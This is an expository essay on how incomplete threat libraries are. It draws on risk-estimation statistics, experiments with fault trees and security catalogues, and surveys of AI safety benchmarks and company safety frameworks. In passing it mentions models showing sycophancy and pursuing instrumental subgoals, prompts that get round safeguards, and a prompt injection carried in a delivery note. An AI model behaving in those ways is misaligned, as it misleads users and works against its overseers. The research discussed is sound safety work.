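This evidence is unreliable if analysts move every surprise onto the list, because the "other" category will then show no incidents however often surprises happen. A company could suffer five unforeseen incidents in a year, add all five to its list, and truthfully report that nothing in "other" has ever occurred. It would learn more from counting how often it has had to add something to the list. The third part of the triplet is also hard to fill in, since "other" may include both trivial faults and catastrophes.

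More than thirty years later, Garrick still thought incompleteness was the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis, even for nuclear plants. But *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* (Garrick, 2018) attributed much of the incompleteness to choice. Engineers knew how to do more complete assessments but didn't, often because regulations didn't require them. Garrick blamed the loss of cooling in one reactor at Fukushima on a failure to fully understand how its valves would operate under degraded conditions, and a more thorough analysis could presumably have revealed how they would.

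A team doesn't need a complete list to make a sound decision. *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2019) treats a set of scenarios as comprehensive if the remaining uncertainty is small enough to decide conclusively whether the system is safe. To apply this standard, a team needs some idea of how much is missing. Statisticians have worked for decades on estimating what a sample leaves out, mostly using data on animals and words.

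### Good-Turing: estimating from surprises

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) uses the example of coloured balls, drawn from an urn and put back after each draw, to explain a flaw in the obvious way of estimating how common each colour is. If a quarter of the draws are red, the obvious estimate for red is 25%. But the estimates for all the colours drawn so far then add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for colours not yet drawn.

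Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published a better estimate, for which he gave much of the credit to Turing. Let N be the number of observations and n₁ the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. Then:

probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ n₁ ÷ N

Suppose a company has recorded 40 incidents with its AI system and sorted them by kind, and 6 of the incidents are each the only one of their kind. The estimated probability that the next incident will be of a kind the company has not seen yet is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%.

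This works because each incident can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the other 39. Six of the 40 incidents are the only one of their kind, so each would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 39. If the next incident comes from the same source, the chance that it will be a surprise should also be about 6 in 40.

With only 40 incidents, the estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the expected squared error at about 0.61 ÷ N at worst. For 40 incidents, that gives a typical error of about 12 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate itself. The company would need 640 incidents to reduce the error to about 3 points. Good also warns that his results apply better when n₁ is large.

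*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator of the missing probability is consistent, in relative terms, for every possible distribution. Even with more data, an estimate can be off by a large factor when the missing probability is tiny. This matters for AI because some of the gravest threats are presumably very rare.

Good's method also assumes a random sample, and a company's incident log is unlikely to be one. Staff report some kinds of incident more readily than others. People may also copy one successful trick thirty times in a week, which raises N but not n₁ and makes the estimate too low.

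A more basic difficulty for threat libraries is that somebody has to decide what counts as a kind. A biologist can usually tell whether two butterflies belong to the same species, but whether two chatbot incidents are the same kind depends on how finely the company sorts them. The estimated chance of a surprise is zero if the company files all 40 incidents under "malfunction", because no kind has then occurred only once, and 100% if it treats every incident as unique. Broad categories make a list look complete for the same reason that four boxes can contain every threat. An estimate of 15% is therefore meaningful only alongside the categories used to produce it.

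The estimate also doesn't give the number of missing kinds. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) separates the missing probability from the number of unseen species, for which statisticians use other estimators. The 15% might belong to one fairly common kind of incident or to a thousand rare ones. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Efron and Thisted (1976) studied how many words Shakespeare knew. His works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of which appear only once. They estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more, which would be over half of his vocabulary. Yet these words would probably make up only a small part of a newly discovered play, because writers mostly use common words.

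### Capture-recapture: estimating from overlap

A team without a long record of incidents can estimate what it has missed by having two analysts search separately. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, takes the method from ecology, where a researcher catches and marks some frogs in a pond, releases them, and later counts how many marked frogs turn up in a second catch. In software, the second catch is a second team of reviewers. If the first analyst finds *a* threats, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, then:

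total number of threats ≈ (*a* × *b*) ÷ *m*

Suppose one analyst finds 20 threats and a second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second analyst found half of the first analyst's threats. If she also found half of all threats, there are 30 in total. The analysts found 25 between them, so about 5 are missing.

Now suppose both analysts worked from the same threat library and found 14 threats in common, while each analyst's total stayed the same.

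| | Separate searches | Same library |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first analyst | 20 | 20 |
| Found by the second analyst | 15 | 15 |
| Found by both | 10 | 14 |
| Different threats found | 25 | 21 |
| Estimated total | 30 | 21.4 |
| Estimated number missing | 5 | 0.4 |

The analysts have now found fewer threats between them, yet the formula suggests that they have missed almost none. If there are really 30 threats, they have missed nine. Because both used the same library, they found and missed many of the same threats, which makes their combined list look more complete than it is. Geer recommends a corrected formula, ((*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1)) − 1, but it makes little difference here, giving 29.5 for the separate searches and 21.4 again for the shared library.

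The estimate can be wrong even if the analysts don't share a library. The method also assumes that every threat is equally easy to find, just as it assumes that every frog is equally likely to be caught. Almost any two analysts would list prompt injection because it is so well known, while few would think of a delivery note. Obvious threats increase the overlap between lists and make the estimate too low. But if a security engineer and a child psychologist each find only the threats they were trained to find, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

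Some recent evidence suggests that two analysts should finish their own lists before comparing them. *VADE* (2026) describes a system that produces data for AI agents, in which a second worker normally derives each answer without seeing the first analysis. The developers took 133 defects that this procedure had caught and gave an inspector the faulty analyses along with the evidence. The inspector found 57% of the defects and missed 32% entirely. Most of the missed defects were serious enough that fixing them had changed the core conclusion. The test included only defects that the independent worker had already caught, so it does not show how many the inspector would have caught and the worker missed.

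Analysts also need to keep their lists separate until someone has counted the overlap. The calculation in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) requires the number of defects that only the first inspector found, the number that only the second found, and the number that both found. In the example with separate searches, these are 10, 5 and 10. A workshop where everyone writes on one shared board loses this information. Two analysts may be too few. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable results in software inspection at four inspectors, more than many teams could spare.

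Someone must then decide which entries match. Spring raises this problem for fuzzing, in which testers run a program on many generated inputs to see what makes it fail. He concludes that capture-recapture does not work there, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability and because the results are not independent. Analysts who compare written threats have a similar difficulty. If one writes "malicious delivery note" and the other writes "untrusted text reaches the model", counting them as a match raises the overlap and lowers the estimated total.

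*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions another way to estimate the number of flaws, which is to plant known ones and see how many the testers find. If testers find 8 of 10 planted flaws and 40 real ones, the total number of real flaws is about 50. But people can plant only flaws they have thought of, so the same blind spots may remain.

Neither estimate measures severity, which matters if a team uses one to decide when to stop searching. The five missing threats might all be minor, such as garbled greetings, or one of them might expose every customer's address. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a study of risk analysis at a chemical plant, Taylor (1981) wrote that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated, but the estimators give only the number of missing threats.

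Both estimates also no longer hold when the system changes. Geer assumes that the population stays the same between the two catches, and *Vulnerability Forecasting* adds that an estimate for a fixed body of code may have little value if developers are changing the code quickly. Good's method likewise assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If the shop starts letting its chatbot issue refunds, the 40 incidents from before the change don't show how refunds will go wrong.

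## Experiments on people who work from lists

Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to estimate the probability of "other", the entry that stands for every scenario the analysts have not thought of. In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) had already tested whether people can do this. They showed people a fault tree with a branch for each kind of problem and another for everything else. People who saw a tree with large branches missing gave far too little weight to the unnamed problems.

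### A car that will not start

The tree showed possible causes of a car failing to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and the main figures. Students had to think of 100 trips delayed by at least a minute and estimate how many of the delays came from each branch. Ninety-three students saw a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches.

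Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of delays to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Leaving the first three branches off the tree doesn't make those causes less common, so students who saw the shorter tree should have attributed 46.8% of delays to "all other problems", but they attributed 14%.

| Who took part, and which branches were missing | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if people had allowed for the missing branches | "Other" as people estimated it |
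|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The rest of the missing share went to the remaining branches. Without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% and the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%. A team that allocated its safety budget using estimates like these would spend too much on the threats in its library.

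The students read in the instructions that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and that the catch-all branch was there for this reason. Their estimates for that branch, "other," were still too low by a factor of about three. Every group read this warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of the overall chance of a starting failure than people who saw the full tree. If the same happens with threat libraries, an incomplete list could make a whole system look safer than a complete list would.

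Expertise seems to reduce people's neglect of missing branches without eliminating it. The mechanics in the table had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as "almost as insensitive" as lay people, which seems a little harsh because, with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16% for the students. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the size of this difference is uncertain. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

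The car experiment has limits as a guide to threat libraries. The correct answer came from other people's estimates rather than garage records. The missing branches were also large, accounting for 38% to 53% of delays. Most gaps in a current threat library are presumably smaller for most systems, though a team that assessed a chatbot with a 2022 card deck may have been in a similar position to the students.

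### Why unnamed problems lose weight

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility.

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A branch labelled "battery" makes people think of flat batteries, while "all other problems" brings nothing in particular to mind. To isolate this effect, Russo and Kolzow separately observed which causes of a fault people came up with. They concluded that biased availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood.

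Ambiguity can also raise a branch's share, even when nobody has forgotten a cause. A corroded cable, for example, could belong under "battery" or "starting system", and someone whose tree has no starting branch may sensibly file it under "battery". Russo and Kolzow checked for this by looking at how people sorted causes into categories, and found that ambiguity adds to the problem whenever the designers of a tree can't eliminate it. Some of the missing share in the car experiment may therefore have gone to other branches for good reasons.

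People might also trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. With a competent engineer, that trust would be reasonable and would justify a low estimate for "other". Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the story that accompanied the tree, and could not trace any of the underestimate to it. Credibility might still matter more for a real threat library, which can have the backing of a government agency or 170 experts.

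Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, developed a general account that fits these results. They propose that people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. Each description A has a certain support, *s*(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. When people compare A with an alternative B:

judged probability of A = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

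If someone unpacks A into two named parts, A₁ and A₂, the parts together have at least as much support as the original description:

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂)

People usually judge the same event to be more probable when its parts are named. Naming the parts reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes those possibilities more vivid.

The students' estimates give a rough idea of how large this effect can be. If the percentages from the full tree are taken as the support for each branch, battery, fuel and engine have 53.3 points in total, and everything else has 46.8. Students with the shortened tree gave "other" only 14%, which corresponds to about 8.7 points (8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 53.3) = 14%). "Other" already had 7.8 points in the full tree, so it gained only about one point when it also had to cover starting, ignition and mischief, which had 39 points as named branches.

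The theory also fits another finding from the car study. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people gave the two together more weight than the single branch. Adding detail without splitting branches had only small effects. People may also have started by giving every branch an equal share and then adjusted too little, which would explain the effect of splitting even if it didn't change what came to mind.

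The way a threat library divides up risks could affect how a team ranks them. Suppose a library has twelve entries on attacks and one on accidents. A team may conclude that attacks are the main danger, even if they have more entries only because the library's makers knew more about them or found them easier to tell apart.

### Catalogues for a control tower

The students in the car study had to allow for missing problems in their estimates, but a team with a threat library has to find the problems. Researchers have studied that task mostly in computer security.

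*A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which participants analysed the security risks of a remotely operated airport tower. Controllers of such a tower watch the runway from a distant centre through cameras and other sensors. Participants received a description of the system and a list of the assets to protect, then identified threats and chose security controls. Some used a catalogue written for air traffic management, with 32 threats and 51 controls in 155 pages. Others used a general catalogue from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, with 621 threats and 1,444 controls in about 2,500 pages. Independent experts from industry rated the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

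*Which Security Catalogue Is Better for Novices?* (Labunets, Paci and Massacci, 2015) had earlier reported no difference in the quality of results between an air traffic catalogue and a general one. Eighteen master's students worked in pairs, five pairs with the air traffic catalogue and four with the general one. Threats were rated 3.33 on average with the air traffic catalogue and 3.08 with the general one, while controls were rated 3.27 and 3.58. The students still found the air traffic catalogue more useful, so their impression of a list was a poor guide to how well they worked with it. Because every pair had a catalogue, the experiment can't show whether novices do better with a list than without one.

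The evidence that catalogues help comes from the professionals. Fifteen people from Italian air traffic companies each worked alone on the same tower. Nine had security knowledge, and four of those used a catalogue. The ratings for their threats averaged 4.12 on a five-point scale, against 2.80 for the five who worked without one. The ratings for their controls averaged 3.75, against 2.80 for the other five. Both differences were large and statistically significant. With only nine people, though, one or two unusually good analysts could account for much of the gap.

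The other six professionals had no security background, and all of them used a catalogue. Their threats averaged 2.50. *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls*, by De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment and concludes that these non-experts matched the quality of security experts who worked without one. Labunets and colleagues later called the comparison inconclusive, since their tests showed neither a significant difference between the two groups nor equivalence. The later reading is better, because a sample of eleven people can easily fail to reveal a real difference, and the result does not justify replacing a company's security staff with a catalogue.

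The people who knew most about security gained from the list even though they presumably knew what was on it, perhaps because they used it to check their own ideas. In interviews that Labunets and colleagues held with 20 air traffic specialists, some said they would open a catalogue only after brainstorming. Novices have to use it as a source of answers and may not be able to tell which entries apply. One participant who had no catalogue said that people nearby using the general one "were lost in the pages" and kept coming back to the same two or three items.

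The ratings measure the quality of the threats and controls that analysts reported, which is narrower than success in finding threats. Analysts received a "good" if their threats were specific to the tower, and an "excellent" if the threats were also significant and the controls effective. Labunets and colleagues chose not to count threats, because people with a catalogue could copy out any number of irrelevant entries. That was sensible, but it means the ratings don't show how many threats each analyst missed. An analyst who described five familiar threats well could score higher than one who also spotted something new but described it badly. The three raters agreed only moderately.

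Other research on reusing security knowledge is less encouraging. Labunets and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Yskout and others gave designers with limited security expertise a set of security patterns, which are standard solutions to known problems. The designers who used the patterns did not produce more secure designs. Patterns are lists of solutions rather than threats, but the result is a reason not to assume that a catalogue improves people's work because it looks useful.

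### Two teams and six categories

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, sorts security threats into six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining more access than one should have). Analysts start from the system, drawing a diagram of how data move through it. They then use a table to see which categories to consider for each kind of element, and a catalogue to find examples. The method therefore combines a taxonomy with a threat library.

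Researchers usually score STRIDE analyses in three ways. Productivity is the number of correct threats people find per hour. Precision is the share of their reported threats that are correct. Recall, the only one of the three that directly measures what people miss, is the share of the threats in an answer key that they find.

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) watched two teams of professionals analyse a phone app that updates vehicle software. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, going through the elements of the diagram in turn and then ranking the threats. A team of four used a variant, first marking the most important assets and then looking for threats to them. Both teams had a day of training and up to six hours for the analysis.

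| | Each element in turn | Most important assets first |
|---|---|---|
| Threats the team wrote down | 27 | 13 |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 |
| High-priority threats among these | 4 | 8 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The two teams found nearly the same number of correct threats, but only six were the same. Together they found 19, and neither team found much more than two thirds of those. Someone who read only one report could not have known that threats were missing, because neither report contained an incorrect threat. The element-by-element team's other 15 threats were too vague to assess. One read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The other team described the same threat and a way to carry it out.

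The capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of 26 threats (12 × 13 ÷ 6), including seven that both teams missed. This figure isn't very reliable. The shared categories probably make it too low, while one team's decision to skip less important parts of the diagram makes it too high.

The element-by-element team missed four of the eight high-priority threats that the other team found, and its list of categories did not cause every miss. For one of the places where the other team found a threat, the element-by-element team wrote in its report, "Repudiation is not a problem." The category had made the team consider repudiation, but the team couldn't think of an attack, or didn't discuss it for long enough, and moved on.

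That team also finished about an hour before the other one. This looks like checklist use, with people stopping when they reach the end of the diagram, but it is hard to be sure. Each method had only one team, one member of the faster team arrived half an hour late on the last day, and Tuma and colleagues suspect that some differences came from how each team worked together. Both teams used STRIDE, so the study can't show how much the six categories helped.

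A team's confidence would not be a good signal that it can stop looking for risks. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. In another study, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Both studies suggest discounting a team's feeling that it has found nearly everything, although neither was about the completeness of a list.

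In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) asked 45 master's students to analyse a home monitoring system. Some went through a diagram of the system element by element, while others looked at the interactions between elements. As in the original experiment, the two variants did not differ significantly in productivity or precision. The statistical tests did not show that they were equivalent either. The students did slightly better with the interaction method, which Microsoft's documentation treats as better suited to experts, but the difference was not significant.

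In both experiments, students found more threats of spoofing, tampering, information disclosure and denial of service than of repudiation and elevation of privilege. The systems may have had fewer threats in the last two categories, or the students may have found them harder to think about, even though both were on the list. Tuma and colleagues noted that the professionals they studied often argued about where spoofing ended and repudiation or tampering began.

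The original experiment found a significant difference in recall, but the replication unfortunately measured only productivity and precision. Recall matters most for studying what analysts miss. A team could report three obvious threats in ten minutes, all of them correct, and score very well on productivity and precision. Tuma and colleagues note that in earlier studies of STRIDE, analysts often overlooked threats even when trying to cover everything.

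Results about methods of analysis can also change from one experiment to the next. Mbaka and Tuma describe two earlier studies that compared a visual method of risk assessment with a textual one. In the first, people found threats more effectively with the visual method. In the second, a replication, the threats and controls they produced with the two methods were statistically equivalent in quality.

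### Reading with a checklist

Software engineers have compared lists with other ways of finding faults since the 1990s. In a software inspection, people read code or a design document to look for them before anyone runs the program. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, had graduate students inspect descriptions of what a system should do. Some students read without guidance, some used a checklist, and others used a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of fault.

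Students with a checklist found no more faults than students without guidance. Those with scenarios had a higher detection rate than either group. Porter, Votta and Basili separately counted the faults that the scenarios were not designed to reveal. Students using scenarios found these about as well as the other students did, so the narrow instructions apparently did not stop them from noticing other faults.

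Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) repeated the comparison in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* and found no evidence that people did better with scenarios. These two experiments therefore don't show a dependable advantage for either checklists or scenarios. The finding about other faults still counts against the idea that directing people's attention always makes them miss more elsewhere.

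### Finding more while overlooking more

A threat library may help a team find the threats it lists and may also reduce the attention the team pays to other threats. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 threats matter for a system and a library contains 12 of them. An experiment that counts only the total number of threats found can miss reduced attention to the other 8.

| | Without the library | With the library |
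|---|---|---|
| Listed threats found, out of 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Unlisted threats found, out of 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Total found | 10 | 13 |

The team found three more threats with the library, so a researcher who reported only the totals would conclude that it helped. Whether this was a good trade depends on what the team would have done about the two unlisted threats it no longer found. An auditor or a customer who uses the same library is likely to raise the listed threats again, but there may be nobody else looking for the unlisted ones.

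The case for lists is stronger than this example may suggest. The security experts with catalogues did much better work than those without. The car experiment also supports long lists, because people gave a problem far more weight when it appeared by name in the tree. Leaving a serious, common threat off the list to encourage independent thinking would be a mistake.

The evidence that lists reduce attention to what they omit is strong for estimates of likelihood but much weaker for searches. Russo and Kolzow's finding about availability suggests that searches could suffer in the same way. However, the inspection experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili is evidence against this. The remark about people returning to the same two or three items is only an anecdote, and it may reflect the use of a 2,500-page catalogue more than lists in general.

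Researchers could test this by applying the method of the car experiment to a search for threats. They would remove entries at random from a threat library and give the shortened version to some teams, the full version to others, and no library to the rest. Then they would count how many of the removed threats each team found. If teams with the shortened library found fewer of them than teams with no library, the list would have drawn attention away from its gaps. Comparing teams with the full library to teams with none would show how much the entries themselves helped.

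### Students, small systems and answer keys

Many of the participants in these experiments were students, which favours lists, because a novice without one may have few ideas about what could go wrong. Most of Mbaka and Tuma's students were new to secure design, and only about a fifth had a background in cybersecurity. People on a working team know more about their own system. The support worker at the shop, for example, knows what customers type into delivery notes. An experiment with students can't show how much a list would help a team use such knowledge or distract them from it.

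The systems were also small and well described. Tuma and colleagues gave their teams about 20 pages to read, including the training material. An airport tower or a vehicle update app has a more definite purpose than a general-purpose AI model. A security catalogue may therefore cover more of what matters for the tower than an AI threat library does for a chatbot, though these experiments did not test that. If it does, teams that assess chatbots would miss more by stopping at the end of the list.

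To measure recall, somebody has to write down the correct threats beforehand, and that answer key is also a list. Whoever writes it can leave things out for the same reasons as the maker of a threat library. If they use STRIDE to write it, people who use STRIDE will tend to score well, and someone who proposes a threat outside STRIDE's six categories may get no credit. Researchers can have experts judge every unexpected answer, as Tuma and colleagues did with each threat their teams reported. But without a key, they can't count the threats that every team missed.

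The description of the system also limits which threats participants can find. They usually can't visit the control tower, talk to its staff or watch it on a busy day. They work from the description, and whoever wrote it decided which details were relevant. In an experiment on the shop's chatbot, students could find the malicious delivery note only if the description mentioned that the chatbot reads delivery notes. The writer would probably have included that detail because they already had the threat in mind.

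## Surveys of what catalogues, benchmarks and company frameworks cover

Fischhoff and colleagues knew exactly what the shortened tree in the car experiment left out because they had removed the branches themselves. Nobody has a complete list of AI risks to compare a threat library with, but researchers can compare many lists with one another, or with a standard they choose, and count what each list lacks.

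### How much of the field one list covers

The MIT repository allows such a comparison because Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks from 65 documents into the same 24 subdomains and recorded which subdomains each document mentions. They started with the existing classification that best suited their material and changed its categories whenever a risk did not fit.

The average document mentions 8 of the 24 subdomains, the narrowest mentions one, and the broadest mentions 19. A low number is not always a fault, since a classification of privacy risks need not cover jobs. But a team that uses one of these documents as its only library will typically get no prompt for two thirds of the subdomains.

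| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 6% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 9% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| Competitive dynamics (companies or states racing each other) | 21% | 1% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

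The size of a gap depends on whether one counts documents or entries. Only about three of the 65 documents (5%) mention multi-agent risks, but between them they supply nearly 50 entries. That gives the subject three times as large a share of the entries as competitive dynamics, so someone who counted only entries would think it reasonably well covered.

Using several lists improves coverage a good deal. Based on these percentages, five documents picked at random would together mention about 20 of the 24 subdomains. But there is a 78% chance that none of the five would mention multi-agent risks, and an 85% chance that none would mention AI welfare (whether AI systems might have interests of their own). To fill those gaps, a team would have to search specifically for documents on these subjects, which it can do only if it already suspects that they matter.

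Even these figures overstate coverage, because a document counts as covering a subdomain if it mentions a single risk there. The 24 subdomains also come from the documents themselves, so a risk that none of them mentions cannot lower any document's coverage. In about a quarter of entries, the source leaves unclear whether the risk arises before or after deployment, and in 31% it leaves unclear whether anyone intends the outcome.

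### One new heading in 31 documents

The repository began in August 2024 with 777 entries from 43 documents, and has since grown to over 1,700 from 74. The newer documents added about 30 entries each on average, compared with 18 for the original ones. Two documents that both warn about leaked personal data produce two entries, so the more than 900 added entries are not necessarily all new risks.

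The headings are a better guide to what was new. Over the same period the team added one subdomain, bringing the total from 23 to 24. It was probably multi-agent risks, since that subdomain comes last in the taxonomy and few documents cover it. Anyone who relied on the 2024 headings would have had no prompt to consider what happens when their system interacts with other AI systems, because any entry on the subject would have been under a broader heading. Yet people had known since at least the flash crash of 2010 that automated systems from different companies can do serious damage together.

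The 31 further documents called for only one new subdomain, which suggests that the 2024 version was nearly complete at that level of detail. The need for a new subdomain shows that something was missing, but risks can also be missing when no new subdomain is needed, because one as broad as "Lack of capability or robustness" can absorb most new malfunctions without any change.

### Benchmarks mostly test what people already know

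A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models, with a rule for scoring the answers. It is also a kind of list, because it can reveal failures only on the things somebody decided to test.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched conference papers and preprints for "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They stopped when further papers showed no new patterns, after about 160, and then coded 50 more as a check. One author coded each benchmark and another reviewed the result. They sorted the benchmarks with the matrix of known and unknown risks that Wisakanto and colleagues had used, and they advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

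| What the benchmark tests | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | 81% | ToxiGen, which tests for documented kinds of toxic text |
| Known unknowns | 33 | 16% | GPTFuzz, which generates new prompts to get round a model's safeguards |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | 2% | CARNOVEL, which tests driving systems in conditions unlike their training data |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | 1% | LLMArena, in which several models interact |

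Yu and colleagues regard the imbalance as a blind spot. It results partly from the purpose of benchmarks. A company that has corrected a flaw wants to know whether it has returned in the next model, and a fixed test of a known problem is the right tool for that. Used this way, a benchmark is more like the surgical checklist than the threat library. Problems arise if people treat a good score as evidence that a model is safe in general. Yu and colleagues' warning about unwarranted confidence is plausible, but they coded benchmarks rather than studying the people who use them, so the survey can't show how often this happens.

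Makers could reduce the danger by stating what their benchmark leaves out, but only 72 of the 210 (34%) do so explicitly. AIR 2024 does well on a related point, since its makers compared it with three earlier benchmarks. The broadest covered 71% of the risk categories at the third level of AIR's taxonomy and omitted automated decision-making, among other categories. But AIR's makers drew those categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, so a benchmark could cover every category and still miss risks that no regulator or company had written down.

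The form of the tests also limits what they can detect. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use a fixed set of data and 143 consist of single exchanges, in which the model answers one question. A single-exchange benchmark would not detect a lonely user's growing dependence on a chatbot over six months, however many questions it contained. It would also miss a threat that depends on the model's access to an order database and a mail tool.

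Counting benchmarks by type also leaves out how severe each risk is and how many people are exposed to it. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the distinction with prior research, a standard or a published policy. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of their own on how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a good response 12.5% of the time, but Yu and colleagues estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate rests on assumptions about how often teenagers seek such advice, so the exact factor means little, but equal scores can clearly correspond to very different amounts of harm.

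### Whether a benchmark can test an unknown unknown

Yu and colleagues classify two benchmarks as covering risks nobody has thought of, although the need for a scoring rule seems to make such benchmarks impossible. Whoever writes the rule needs some idea of what they are looking for.

Perez and others used language models to write large numbers of test questions. According to Yu and colleagues, this revealed unanticipated behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and instrumental subgoals (aims, such as gaining resources, that a system pursues because they would help with almost any other goal). Researchers had been warning about instrumental subgoals for more than a decade, though the results may well have surprised the people who ran the tests. Under Yu and colleagues' own definitions, a behaviour that people anticipate without fully understanding is a known unknown.

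The coders also recorded that Perez and others' benchmark uses fixed data and single exchanges, like most of the 170 tests of known risks. Any surprising results came when the researchers first ran the questions. Anyone who reruns them on a new model today is testing for a known risk, so the label "unknown unknown" fits the original experiment better than the benchmark.

LLMArena is a stronger candidate because it places several models in a changing environment, without fixed data or a simple pass or fail. The models may do something that no one designed the test to detect, such as following one another like a herd. But LLMArena is designed to assess capabilities, and its scores measure those, so a person would still have to watch the models and notice that something odd had happened.

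A benchmark can therefore create conditions for unexpected behavior, but it can't score that behavior, so the count of two is less informative than it looks. It would be more useful to know how many benchmarks leave models room to do something unexpected, and how many teams read the transcripts as well as the scores.

The smaller categories are also less reliable than the large one. Adversarial GLUE and Adversarial VQA both use inputs designed to make models fail, one with text and the other with questions about images, but the coders put the first among the unknown knowns and the second among the known unknowns. Another of the five unknown knowns is a 2017 paper by Berman and Albright about children's rights in a world of big data. The coders marked it "not applicable" both for fixed data and for single exchanges, which suggests that it isn't a test. Reclassifying a few such cases would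 hardly change the 81%, but it could halve the number of unknown knowns.

### What companies promise to look for

Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and controlling catastrophic risks from their most advanced models, following a 2024 summit in Seoul where companies committed to publish them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored each framework against 65 criteria on behalf of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the practice being assessed, 10% means it barely acknowledges it, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard.

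Risk identification makes up a quarter of the overall score. Within that quarter, handling known risks counts for 40%, modelling how risks could lead to harm for 40%, and searching for unknown risks for 20%. The search for unknown risks consists of open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for problems nobody has specified in advance. The company's own red teaming counts for 70% of this part and third-party red teaming for 30%. Because the search is worth only 5% of the overall score, a company could in principle score 95% without doing one.

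For full marks, a company would have to commit to searching, before release, for new types of risk or new ways for familiar risks to arise. It would also have to explain why the people searching have enough time, access and expertise. Stelling and colleagues found no company that came close to meeting these requirements.

| Company | Overall | Search for unknown risks before release | Watch for new risks after release |
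|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7% | 5% |
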